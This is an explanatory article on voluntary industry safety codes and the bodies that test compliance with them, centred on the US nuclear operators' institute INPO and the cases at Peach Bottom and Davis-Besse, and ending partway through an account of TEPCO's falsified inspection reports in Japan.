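# Voluntary safety codes backed by testing bodies: nuclear power, aviation, medical devices and frontier AI

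## How voluntary codes and testing bodies work

A voluntary safety code is a set of safety practices that companies agree to follow although no law requires them to. Chemical makers, oil drillers, airlines, nuclear utilities, medical device manufacturers and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have adopted such codes. A code is usually accompanied by a testing body, an organisation whose technical staff examine products, sites or records to see whether they comply with the code.

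Some of these schemes have changed how people do dangerous work. Others have produced certificates, policies and training records without changing the work, an outcome called compliance theatre. The wording of the code explains only part of the difference. Much also depends on who drafts the code, who checks compliance, who learns the results and who can act on them.

### Four jobs

Every scheme involves four jobs: writing the code, testing firms against it, seeing the results, and imposing a consequence on a firm that falls short. One association may do all four, or each may fall to a different party. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, give a slightly longer list for private rules in international business and argue that a voluntary scheme can involve every function of a government regulator.

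A weak code limits what the other three jobs can achieve. In US offshore drilling, the American Petroleum Institute wrote the main safety standards and was also the industry's chief lobbyist. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the institute's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already reach. The commission pointed out in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that the Interior Department had adopted many of those standards as regulations, so their shortcomings passed into law.

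A code can also be so vague that no firm can fail to meet it. Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry adopted in 1989, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without naming an amount. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, observe that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Test results may go to the firm alone, to its competitors, to its insurer, to a government agency or to the public. The consequences of a poor result can range from an uncomfortable conversation to higher insurance premiums, expulsion from the scheme, a fine or closure.

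### An invented example

Suppose three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, run cable cars on neighbouring mountains. Under their shared code, each firm counts the broken wires in its haul rope every year and replaces the rope if more than 10 of its 200 wires have broken. A new rope costs $400,000. Alder's rope has 4 broken wires. Birch's has 16, but Birch does not know this because its staff count badly. Cedar knows that its rope has 18.

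At first each firm fills in its own form. Alder reports 4 broken wires, Birch reports 7 in good faith, and Cedar reports 9. All three display the trade association's badge, and two worn ropes stay in service.

The firms then bring in an outside tester. Each firm pays for its own test, may drop the tester next year, and is the only one to receive its report. The tester counts 16 broken wires at Birch, and Birch buys a new rope. At Cedar the tester examines the stretch of rope that the manager suggests, finds 9 broken wires and keeps the contract. So the code has changed the behaviour of the firm that erred through ignorance, but not that of the deliberate offender. Potoski and Prakash make a similar distinction in studying ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management. They conjecture that its management routines help firms that break rules unknowingly, while its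 compulsory outside audits restrain firms that break them on purpose. The outside test does not restrain Cedar, because Cedar controls the test.

Suppose instead that the firms pay into a common fund that hires the tester, and that the results go to all three chief executives and the insurer. The tester chooses where to inspect and counts 18 broken wires at Cedar. The insurer adds $150,000 a year to Cedar's premium. Cedar buys a new rope, because the surcharge would cost more than the rope within three years. It could have kept the old rope by leaving the scheme and finding an insurer that asked fewer questions. A government agency with the power to close any line with a worn rope, whether or not its operator is a member, would remove that option.

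An honest, public test backed by the threat of closure doesn't help if Cedar sits on the drafting committee and talks the others into a limit of 20 broken wires. All three firms then pass without replacing anything.

### Regulators, laboratories and notified bodies

A regulator is a government agency with legal power to license an activity, order changes to it, impose fines or stop it. A testing body does not need any of those powers. It may be an industry institute, a private laboratory, or a government agency that tests only with a company's agreement. Some institutes use peer review, in which experts drawn partly from other companies inspect a member's operations.

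An accredited laboratory is a test laboratory whose competence an accreditation body has checked. Accreditation does not show that any given product is safe. In Europe, a notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a government designates to certify products. It has more power than a laboratory because many products cannot be sold in Europe without its certificate, but the manufacturers it may have to refuse also pay its fees.

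*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and divides testing into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aircraft certification, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Governments tended to do more of the work themselves where outsiders could suffer serious harm, where the risks were uncertain, where the information was sensitive and where checking a firm's claims was expensive. The paper does not measure which arrangement works best.

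Purely voluntary or purely governmental systems are rare. In nuclear power, aviation and medical devices, the code is often voluntary but backed by a regulator, and the tester is often not a government body. Even in aviation, engineers employed by a manufacturer may approve technical data on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. Abbott and Snidal note that pressure from customers, campaigners and trade associations makes many legally voluntary codes compulsory in practice.

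The surrounding regulatory system seems to matter a good deal. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore oil and gas workers died in US waters at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both. At the time, the United States relied on the industry's own recommended practices, whereas Britain required each operator to make a formal case that its installation was safe. Differences between companies alone cannot explain the gap, though other differences between the two regions may account for part of it.

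### Why firms join

Voluntary safety codes usually start in industries where competitors share a reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, a decade that included the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to King and Lenox, the industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. A careless firm's accidents therefore hurt the reputations of careful firms too. Jennifer Nash, writing for the US National Academies, found that trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public already distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. But she also notes that firms can benefit from much of an association's work, such as its lobbying, without joining.

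Companies also adopt voluntary codes because they fear legislation, and a code that succeeds in averting a law may leave the public worse protected. American electric utilities opposed federal and state rules on coal ash and pointed to their voluntary "Action Plan". The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Deepwater Horizon commission compares this case with a voluntary programme of 2004 under which the US securities regulator left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

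Firms also join for expertise, which is scarce and hard for governments to afford. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) compared how the health department and the American parent company inspected the same drug factory in Australia. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. The parent company sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. A scheme that pools experts gives a small member access to people it could not hire itself.

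Firms also have insurance and legal reasons to join. An insurer may charge less to a firm that scores well, as the insurer of US nuclear plants does. After an accident, membership can help a firm argue in court that it followed common practice and was not negligent.

### Joining for cover, and testers who go easy

That legal protection is worth most to the firms most likely to need it. Where a scheme cannot keep bad firms out, they have the strongest reason to join, because membership disguises them. Economists call this adverse selection. King and Lenox describe a code as a potential "smoke screen". Without a code, outsiders could learn something from the different ways firms respond to public pressure, but shared membership hides those differences. A related problem, moral hazard, arises after joining, when a firm adopts the code on paper and skips the expensive part because nobody can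 see the omission.

Some sociologists argue that formal penalties are not the only way to discipline members. Embarrassment in front of other chief executives, a gradual change in what managers regard as normal, and the exchange of useful methods can, in their view, also do so. Whether they are right depends largely on how visible each member's performance is. Executives can shame a laggard only if they know who it is, and a member can use a code to hide poor performance only while outsiders cannot judge that performance for themselves.

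Testing should supply that knowledge, but the other standard worry is the auditor's conflict of interest. A tester that depends on the tested firm for its income has a reason to find few problems. Even without corruption, a habit of giving the client the benefit of the doubt is enough to bias the results. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this arrangement in India and found that auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

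Testers can depend on companies for access as well as money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a tester who needs a company's permission to examine its next product may soften a finding to keep that access. They list other ways to pay auditors, including through insurers, regulator-run funds and an industry-wide levy. They recommend none of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

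### Responsive regulation and enforced self-regulation

If self-policing invites evasion and governments lack the inspectors to replace it, regulators need a way to combine self-policing with government enforcement. The best-known approach is responsive regulation. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) presents it as an alternative to choosing between strict state control and deregulation. The regulator begins with persuasion and lets firms police themselves. It imposes harsher measures if a firm abuses this freedom and eases them if the firm reforms. The book depicts these measures as a pyramid, with mild, frequently used ones at the base and severe, rarely used ones at the top.

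They also make the less obvious claim that friendly warnings at the base work better when the sanctions at the top are more severe. A firm that believes the agency could close it down will take a friendly warning seriously, so an agency with heavy sanctions should seldom have to use them. Close cooperation risks capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite argues that only the presence of third parties, such as citizens' groups, prevents capture.

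Enforced self-regulation falls between trusting firms to regulate themselves and imposing rules on them directly. In Braithwaite's original proposal, the government requires each company to write safety rules for its own circumstances. Outside groups can comment on the rules before an agency approves them or sends them back as too lax. The company then pays for its own inspection unit, and government inspectors mainly check that the unit is independent and tough. If managers overrule the unit, its director must report this to the agency or face criminal liability. Breaches of the approved rules are punishable by law. Government inspectors still directly inspect firms too small to afford such a unit.

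Braithwaite's case rests on a distinction between ability and willingness. Company inspectors know the plant and can question anyone in it, but a purely voluntary programme tends to stop only those violations that the company can afford to stop. He also draws on a model by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser to defend rules that differ from firm to firm. In the model a firm complies when

cost of complying < chance of detection × cost if detected.

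If a new rope costs Cedar $400,000 and a worn one carries a one-in-four chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty is $250,000, so Cedar will risk keeping the worn rope. A stricter standard raises the cost of complying and leaves the expected penalty roughly the same. The firms that still comply become safer, but others stop complying, and beyond some point the industry as a whole becomes less safe. Since that point differs between an old factory and a new one, a single rule for both will be too lax for one or too strict for the other.

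### Telling practice from theatre

Certificates and policies exist under both good and bad schemes, so they don't show whether a scheme works. Better evidence comes from a measured change in outcomes, problems that the tester found and the firm had not reported, a firm having to stop work or pay, and the removal of leaders.

A change in outcomes is the strongest evidence that a safety code works, provided that the measure fits the danger. The oil company BP reported that its injury rates and spills fell by roughly 75% between 1999 and 2009. But in 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. US investigators concluded that BP's managers had measured and rewarded the prevention of personal injuries, such as slips and sprains, and had neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions.

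When a tester finds problems that a firm did not report, this shows that the tester looks where the firm would prefer it not to. A long run of clean results is harder to interpret, because it could come from a careful industry or from a tester that misses problems. One remedy is to test the tester. Braithwaite describes a drug company manager who suspected that his laboratory staff assumed low readings were mistakes and recorded weak samples as full strength. He slipped understrength product into the batch to see whether anyone would catch it.

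Stoppages and payments prove that someone is able and willing to impose penalties. Their absence proves less, because Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a credible threat rarely needs to be carried out. Readers then have to look at outcomes to tell whether the threat is working or empty. Removing leaders goes further than a fine, which falls on shareholders, because it affects the people who set budgets and priorities. It is also uncommon, though the US nuclear operators' institute helped bring it about at a Philadelphia utility in 1988, after the government regulator had already shut the plant.

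## The US nuclear operators' institute after Three Mile Island

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which helped to remove the Philadelphia executives, is a non-profit organisation in Atlanta. American nuclear utilities founded it in 1979, and they fund it and sit on its board. Its teams visit every commercial nuclear power station in the country and judge it against standards that are often stricter than the law. INPO resembles the common fund in the cable-car example. A station cannot choose its tester, the other utilities' chief executives and the insurer learn the result, and a government agency can close the station whatever INPO concludes.

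### Origins

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its operators had not realised that a safety valve was stuck open. Jack Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, says essentially the same failure had occurred eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a shift supervisor worked out what was happening and saved the reactor. Nobody passed the lesson on to the rest of the industry.

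Before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility had largely kept to itself, but the accident showed that they would all share the consequences of one company's mistakes. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence afterwards. Plant owners also in effect insure one another against a large accident under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. The presidential commission on the accident called for strict government standards and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later the utilities created INPO.

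Wallace, a former utility executive, recalls that some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed the institute and gave it more authority.

INPO describes how it now works in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. INPO had 22 members, including every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant. It employed about 305 permanent staff, or about 375 people including those on loan from the industry, who usually stay for 18 to 24 months. It also expected to borrow about 650 experts for short assignments during 2025. Most of its budget of about $110 million comes from dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. In 2007 it had 27 members, about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million.

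Utility staff help draft the standards, which range from maintenance and radiation protection to leadership, but INPO makes the final decisions. It adds to the standards when things go wrong. Stations must report events to INPO, which looks for lessons and trends and sends them to the other members. The industry had no such channel before Three Mile Island. INPO's most serious reports to members contain recommendations that every member must act on, and its teams later check that they have.

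### How an evaluation works

INPO starts evaluating a station long before its team visits. Stations send INPO operating data every month, and a monitoring leader, who follows about six stations, looks for early signs of decline. Station managers receive a summary of INPO's view twice a quarter. Before a visit, INPO's staff also observe the plant during busy periods, such as refuelling shutdowns.

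A major visit follows about every two years. Since 2021 INPO has alternated between full reviews and shorter visits. A full review follows the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, the international body the industry set up after Chernobyl, and has a team of roughly 18 to 25. A shorter visit has a basic team of four, which grows if the station's record gives cause for concern.

*Changing Business as Usual*, the Deepwater Horizon commission's account, describes how INPO ran its fuller inspections in 2011. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan, and the rest were peers borrowed for that one inspection, none of them from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks studying the station's data, two weeks on site, a week writing up its findings and perhaps another week going over them with INPO's president.

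On site, the team observes maintenance and, where the timing allows, reactor start-ups, refuelling and emergency drills. It also watches how control-room crews handle equipment failures and emergencies in a simulator. INPO discourages box-ticking, and its reports are not checklists.

The team then gives the station a single grade from 1, the best, to 5. It presents the results to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. It often adds impressions it cannot yet support with data, so that the company can act before performance suffers. INPO also forecasts how each area of the plant's work will develop over the next six months. The station must then say how it will correct the problems, and INPO follows up.

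### Who learns the grade

The chief executives of all the utilities meet each year at an INPO conference, usually in November. The Deepwater Horizon commission wrote in 2011 that INPO's president takes them into a private room and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1, which one former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

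Most plants did well. About 40% received a 1, another 40 to 50% a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. A 5 means problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Because so few plants get poor ratings, those that do are conspicuous in a room of 26 executives. One chief executive said the meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other companies may also lend the struggling one some of their own staff.

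A poor grade is expensive as well as embarrassing. Nuclear utilities insure their own plants against damage, decontamination costs and lost output through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Its members have told INPO to let NEIL see their evaluation reports, and NEIL charges lower premiums to sites with better grades. The commission does not say how large the difference is. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss withdrawing its cover. No utility had tried this. NEIL has largely closed off the option Cedar had in the cable-car example, which was to leave the scheme and find an insurer that asked fewer questions.

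If a member ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive first contacts the member's chief executive, and can then go to the company's board of directors or summon the company before INPO's own board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), it had never needed to do this by then.

### The link with the regulator

INPO has no legal power over a reactor, whereas the NRC can fine an operator or order a shutdown. But INPO's teams look at almost everything that affects how well a plant runs, while NRC inspectors mainly check compliance with federal rules. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

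A memorandum of agreement governs what INPO and the NRC share with each other. INPO gives the NRC selected general documents and part of its operating data, which the NRC uses in overseeing reactors. NRC staff may watch an INPO evaluation if the utility agrees. INPO does not routinely send the NRC its reports on individual stations, although in 2007 it encouraged stations to let NRC staff read the reports on site.

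This confidentiality does not cover violations of the law. If an INPO team finds something that the utility is legally required to report, it tells the managers so that they can report it themselves. If they do not, INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of it.

The NRC relies on INPO more directly for training. Federal rules require utilities to train their staff properly, and the NRC lets them meet this requirement through accreditation by the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which works within INPO's training academy. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that five board members decide each case, three of whom must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The board renews a programme's accreditation every six years and can put it on probation or withdraw it.

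People also move between INPO and the NRC. When President Trump nominated Nieh to the NRC in July 2025, Nieh was a utility executive on loan to INPO, as Nuclear News reported. He had spent almost 20 years at the NRC. Careers like his give the regulator close knowledge of INPO's methods, but they make it harder for outsiders to see the NRC as an independent check on INPO.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's power was still unproven in December 1984, when its inspectors began to report widespread safety problems at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, has used press and company reports to compile a chronology of what followed. A year later INPO listed 431 shortcomings, including 141 in how staff did their jobs. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Philadelphia Electric's chairman that standards were "unacceptably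 low" and would not improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for change.

The letter had little effect, and the NRC sent mixed signals. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 over an incident involving control rods, yet its annual report that month described the plant's operators as well qualified, with a positive attitude to safety. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down. Operators had been sleeping on shift, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls.

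INPO's inspectors returned that October. In one control room they found that 22 of the 23 drawings they examined were out of date, and the plant had more than 6,000 open maintenance requests. The company proposed to reorganise, but an industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the plan. Pate wrote in January 1988 that managers who had been ineffective for years still held the key posts. The company's president resigned in February and its chairman retired in April. The NRC did not approve a restart until April 1989. The company estimated that the shutdown had cost $300 million by then.

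This record supports INPO's reputation as an inspector. Its staff identified the trouble, and traced it to senior management, well over a year before the NRC closed the plant. The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the closure. But INPO's private criticism failed to force change for more than two years. The executives left only after the NRC's order was costing the company about $5 million a month in replacement electricity and INPO's verdict on them had become public.

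### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, a more serious problem surprised both the industry and the NRC at Davis-Besse, the plant whose earlier near miss the industry had failed to learn from. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel and eaten a hole in the steel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the hole was four inches by five, and six inches deep. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the reactor's cooling water, and the designers had not relied on it to withstand the pressure. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

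Evidence of the corrosion dated from at least 1998. Boric acid and particles of corroded metal had clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and more acid had built up on the air coolers and the lid. The NRC knew that nozzles of this kind could crack, but it had allowed the owner, FirstEnergy, to postpone the shutdown needed to inspect them.

An NRC task force concluded that the owner, the regulator and the industry could have prevented the damage. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, all three had failed to follow up relevant experience at other plants. The task force also faulted FirstEnergy for neglecting safety problems and the NRC for not putting together information it already had. In 2004 the GAO added that some of the NRC weaknesses behind the incident were already known and had persisted.

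The finding about other plants' experience reflects badly on INPO, because collecting such experience and making members act on it is one of its main jobs. INPO does not publish its grades, so the official public record does not show how it graded Davis-Besse while the corrosion spread. INPO was also involved in the inquiry that followed, as the root-cause report by FENOC, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, lists an INPO representative among those who assessed the management's decisions.

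In 2003 INPO began sending specialists to plants to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind, and the NRC tightened its own inspections. Many plants replaced their vessel lids with lids made from more crack-resistant alloys. These changes were sensible, but INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting Davis-Besse for years, and both had missed the problem.

### How much of the improvement is INPO's

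American reactors run far better than they did when INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant generated 63% of the electricity it could have produced by running constantly at full power, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns, or scrams, a year. By 2007, INPO reported, the median plant generated more than 91%, most plants had no automatic scrams in a year, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its former level. At the end of 2024 the median plant was available more than 93% of the time, on a slightly different measure that excludes losses beyond its managers' control. Scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024, however, after two years of record lows.

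It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility has belonged to it from the start, so researchers have no similar group of non-members for comparison. In 1998 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to address this by modelling INPO's effect on the reactor fleet. According to Camacho's summary, they found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That finding depends on the model's assumptions about how the fleet would have performed without INPO, which nobody can observe.

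Several other things changed over the same decades. The government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Devanney, who thinks highly of INPO's inspectors, attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity in a market with too many power stations. Some states later opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. Most of the reactors were old designs, and operators had decades to learn and correct the designs' weaknesses.

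The NRC's own data show the same difficulty. King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, calculates in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that yearly scrams since 2020 have been about half the level of 2000 to 2004. Events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. The more serious inspection findings and warning indicators have been about 70% rarer since 2015 than before, but King attributes much of that drop to physical modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous. All these counts begin in 2000, when INPO was already 20 years old.

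Fewer scrams mean fewer sudden upsets for the safety systems to handle, and a lower radiation dose directly benefits workers, but high output is a poorer guide to safety. At Davis-Besse, postponing the inspection would have improved the plant's output figures while the lid corroded.

INPO's campaigns against particular faults offer narrower evidence. Main-generator failures that interrupted or delayed power production doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began sending in specialist teams in 2004 and suspended the visits once performance improved. However, it starts such campaigns when the figures are unusually bad, and some would have recovered anyway. INPO probably deserves a real share of the credit for the industry's improvement, but none of this evidence can show how large.

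### Secrecy, pay and cost

Members may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders, and INPO expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if others could use their words against the company. That is a good reason to protect interviews and detailed reports, but a weaker reason to hide a single grade. Still, a utility that faced a public grade might put more effort into disputing it than into repairing the plant. Secrecy also hampers other authorities. In 1988 Pennsylvania's governor resorted to a formal order to obtain INPO and company files on Peach Bottom. The company appealed, and the state gained access only through an agreement in February 1989.

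The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Basing dues on the number of sites and reactors partly answers this objection, because no utility can reward a lenient team or hire a different one. Each utility also has reason to want the others inspected strictly, and INPO takes advice from a council of outsiders. But the chief executives on the board approve the dues and the budget, and this arrangement does not protect the public if they all prefer a more lenient institute.

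Devanney thinks INPO regulates plants far more effectively than the NRC, but he objects to its cost. He considers it a bloated monopoly that the large utilities control, and says it never weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents. He puts a plant's INPO dues at about the same amount as its liability insurance premium. He would let competing inspection firms do the work if the insurers accepted them. That might cut costs, but plants could then shop around for an inspector, so the insurers would have to be strict enough to reject lenient firms. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that the institute's work saves money because recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million.

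Devanney also tells a story about how inspections can become a formality. The manager of a university research reactor, not an INPO member, used to plant an obvious but harmless error in his paperwork before each NRC visit. The inspector found it, the manager apologised, and both were satisfied. The manager worried much more about the insurers' inspectors.

### Why the model might not suit oil

The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the offshore oil industry to create a safety institute based on INPO's principles. In *Changing Business as Usual*, it argued that oil companies, like nuclear utilities, could all suffer from one firm's disaster and could afford good inspectors. The government also controlled access to the oil, so it could make membership a condition of drilling.

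But the commission warned against copying INPO exactly. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, and a single regulator oversees them closely. Drilling rigs move between geological formations, and their technology keeps changing. Oil companies range from global corporations to small independents. Because they compete with one another, they might refuse to let a rival's engineer see their equipment, or worry that cooperation would expose them to antitrust claims.

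The commission also insisted that the new institute stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because a lobbying organisation could not credibly police its own members. INPO does not lobby for or publicise nuclear power. Some of the other obstacles may be easier to overcome than they look, since the nuclear utilities were also fragmented before Three Mile Island gave them a reason to cooperate.

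### Start-ups outside the institute, and fewer government inspections

Many of the companies now entering the nuclear industry resemble those oil companies more than they resemble INPO's founders. They have novel designs and trade secrets, they have investors to satisfy, and most have never built a reactor. In April 2026 Camacho surveyed the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for new reactors. Only one, Natura Resources, belonged even to INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that programme within the year. Aalo Atomics thought it "too early" to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy left open the possibility of joining, and the other four gave no answer on membership.

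Their hesitation is partly reasonable, because INPO developed around large conventional reactors and some of its standards may not suit small ones. Place replies that people can make mistakes at any plant, and that INPO already works with a new type of gas-cooled reactor in China. He says INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five.

The start-ups have not waited for an answer. Valar Atomics, one of the companies that did not reply to Camacho, and Aalo both had test reactors sustaining a nuclear chain reaction by July, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct*. By November, POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) counted five reactor designs that had reached that stage since June. The pilot reactors run under the Energy Department's authority, and in January Place told Gallier that INPO had not yet decided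 what part to play with them.

INPO accepted its first advanced reactor developer, TerraPower, as a member on July 21, 2026. The company is building a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that it plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. TerraPower was not one of the nine pilot companies, but it already belonged to INPO's supplier programme, and its NRC licensing route will require it to meet the federal training rule, for which INPO runs the accreditation. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of whether companies that have so far needed neither an NRC licence nor INPO's help will join. Those that go on to sell electricity may find membership harder to avoid, because insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

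The NRC is inspecting existing plants less. On March 25, 2026 it adopted changes that, together with changes to security inspections, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites the industry's improved performance, better technology, a 2024 law and an executive order. Two resident inspectors will remain at each operating plant. But the NRC will send a smaller team, and only once every three years, to check how well a plant finds and corrects its own problems, the weakness at both Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse. In April it also voted to halve the resources it devotes to security inspections.

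Nieh has defended the NRC's plans by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture, which makes the regulator more dependent on INPO's judgement. INPO is also reducing its attention to good performers. Almost 70% of its stations were in its lightest monitoring category in January 2026, and it wants 90% there by 2030. Since the NRC takes much of its operating data from INPO, an error in that data could lead both to relax their oversight of the same plant.

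## Severe-accident measures left to nuclear operators in Japan and the United States

Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a specified set of failures and natural hazards, such as a burst cooling pipe or an earthquake of a certain strength. A severe accident goes beyond that set and badly damages the reactor core, which contains the fuel. Operators can still prepare for one by planning how staff would cool the fuel and hold in the radioactive material if the normal safety systems failed, buying the equipment they would need, and practising.

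In the 1980s and 1990s, regulators in Japan and the United States left most preparation for severe accidents to the operators, largely because they thought the plants were safe enough without it. In a 1985 policy statement, the NRC judged that existing American plants posed no undue risk to the public. Reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Japan in 2007 and found no legal rules on such accidents. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) quotes their explanation that the Japanese considered their plants "adequately safe as ensured by preventive measures".

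### Japan's 1992 policy

In July 1992 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a "Roadmap of Accident Management" that asked but did not require operators to prepare for severe accidents. The roadmap covered only accidents that began inside the plant, through mechanical failure or human error. It left out earthquakes and tsunamis, as the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, a government inquiry, pointed out in its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011).

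Officials also played down the risk of losing electricity. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most cooling systems need power to remove that heat. In 1990 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote Japan's safety guides, had endorsed a guideline under which plants did not need to consider a long power failure. While a working group was discussing whether to revise it, the commission's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why plants need not prepare for a blackout of more than 30 minutes. The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) dates the request to October 1992. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, replied that plants would be safe enough if staff controlled them properly. The companies that would have paid for the precautions were therefore arguing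 against them, much as Cedar did from its seat on the drafting committee.

TEPCO began to analyse possible accident sequences in the early 1990s and wrote guidelines for its staff. It also fitted vents at Fukushima Daiichi to release pressure from the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, before it fails. But TEPCO's plans assumed that mains power would soon return, and that batteries and compressed air would be available throughout. They did not cover the loss of the control-room instruments or an accident at several reactors at once, and staff did not train for a long blackout. According to the IAEA, these assumptions matched typical international practice at the time. In 1991 a corroded pipe at Fukushima Daiichi leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, and some of it got into the room that housed Unit 1's emergency power system. Despite this warning, TEPCO's risk studies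 left out flooding.

The tsunami height assumed for the plant rose slowly from the 3.1 metres in its original licences. In 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method that used reliable historical records and ignored prehistoric waves, and TEPCO used it to raise the figure to 5.7 metres and later to 6.1. In 2008 the company made two more calculations. One moved the source of a known tsunami down the coast and gave more than 15 metres. The other was based on a tsunami in the year 869 and gave more than 9. TEPCO treated the first as hypothetical and the second as unsettled science, and built no new defences. It reported such results in 2009 and again in March 2011 to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator since 2001, which did not ask for any construction work.

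### TEPCO's hidden cracks

By then TEPCO's voluntary inspections had already proved a poor source of information for the government. Besides the inspections required by law, the company carried out what it called "self-imposed" inspections of parts inside its reactors. On August 29, 2002, NISA announced that TEPCO had falsified reports of these inspections for years. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, from a Japanese anti-nuclear group, reports that the agency counted 13 of the company's 17 reactors as affected.

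TEPCO reviewed 29 suspect cases and admitted misconduct in 16. Its *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* lists them. In 1993 an inspection at Fukushima Daiichi found a crack in a pipe that sprays cooling water onto the core. Staff fitted four clamps and painted them black to hide them. TEPCO reported the crack to the ministry in 1999 but gave a false date of discovery. In another case, staff used a metal plate to hide cracks in a shroud, the steel cylinder that surrounds the core, while ministry officials inspected it. The English version of an inspection report included several cracks that the Japanese version left out.

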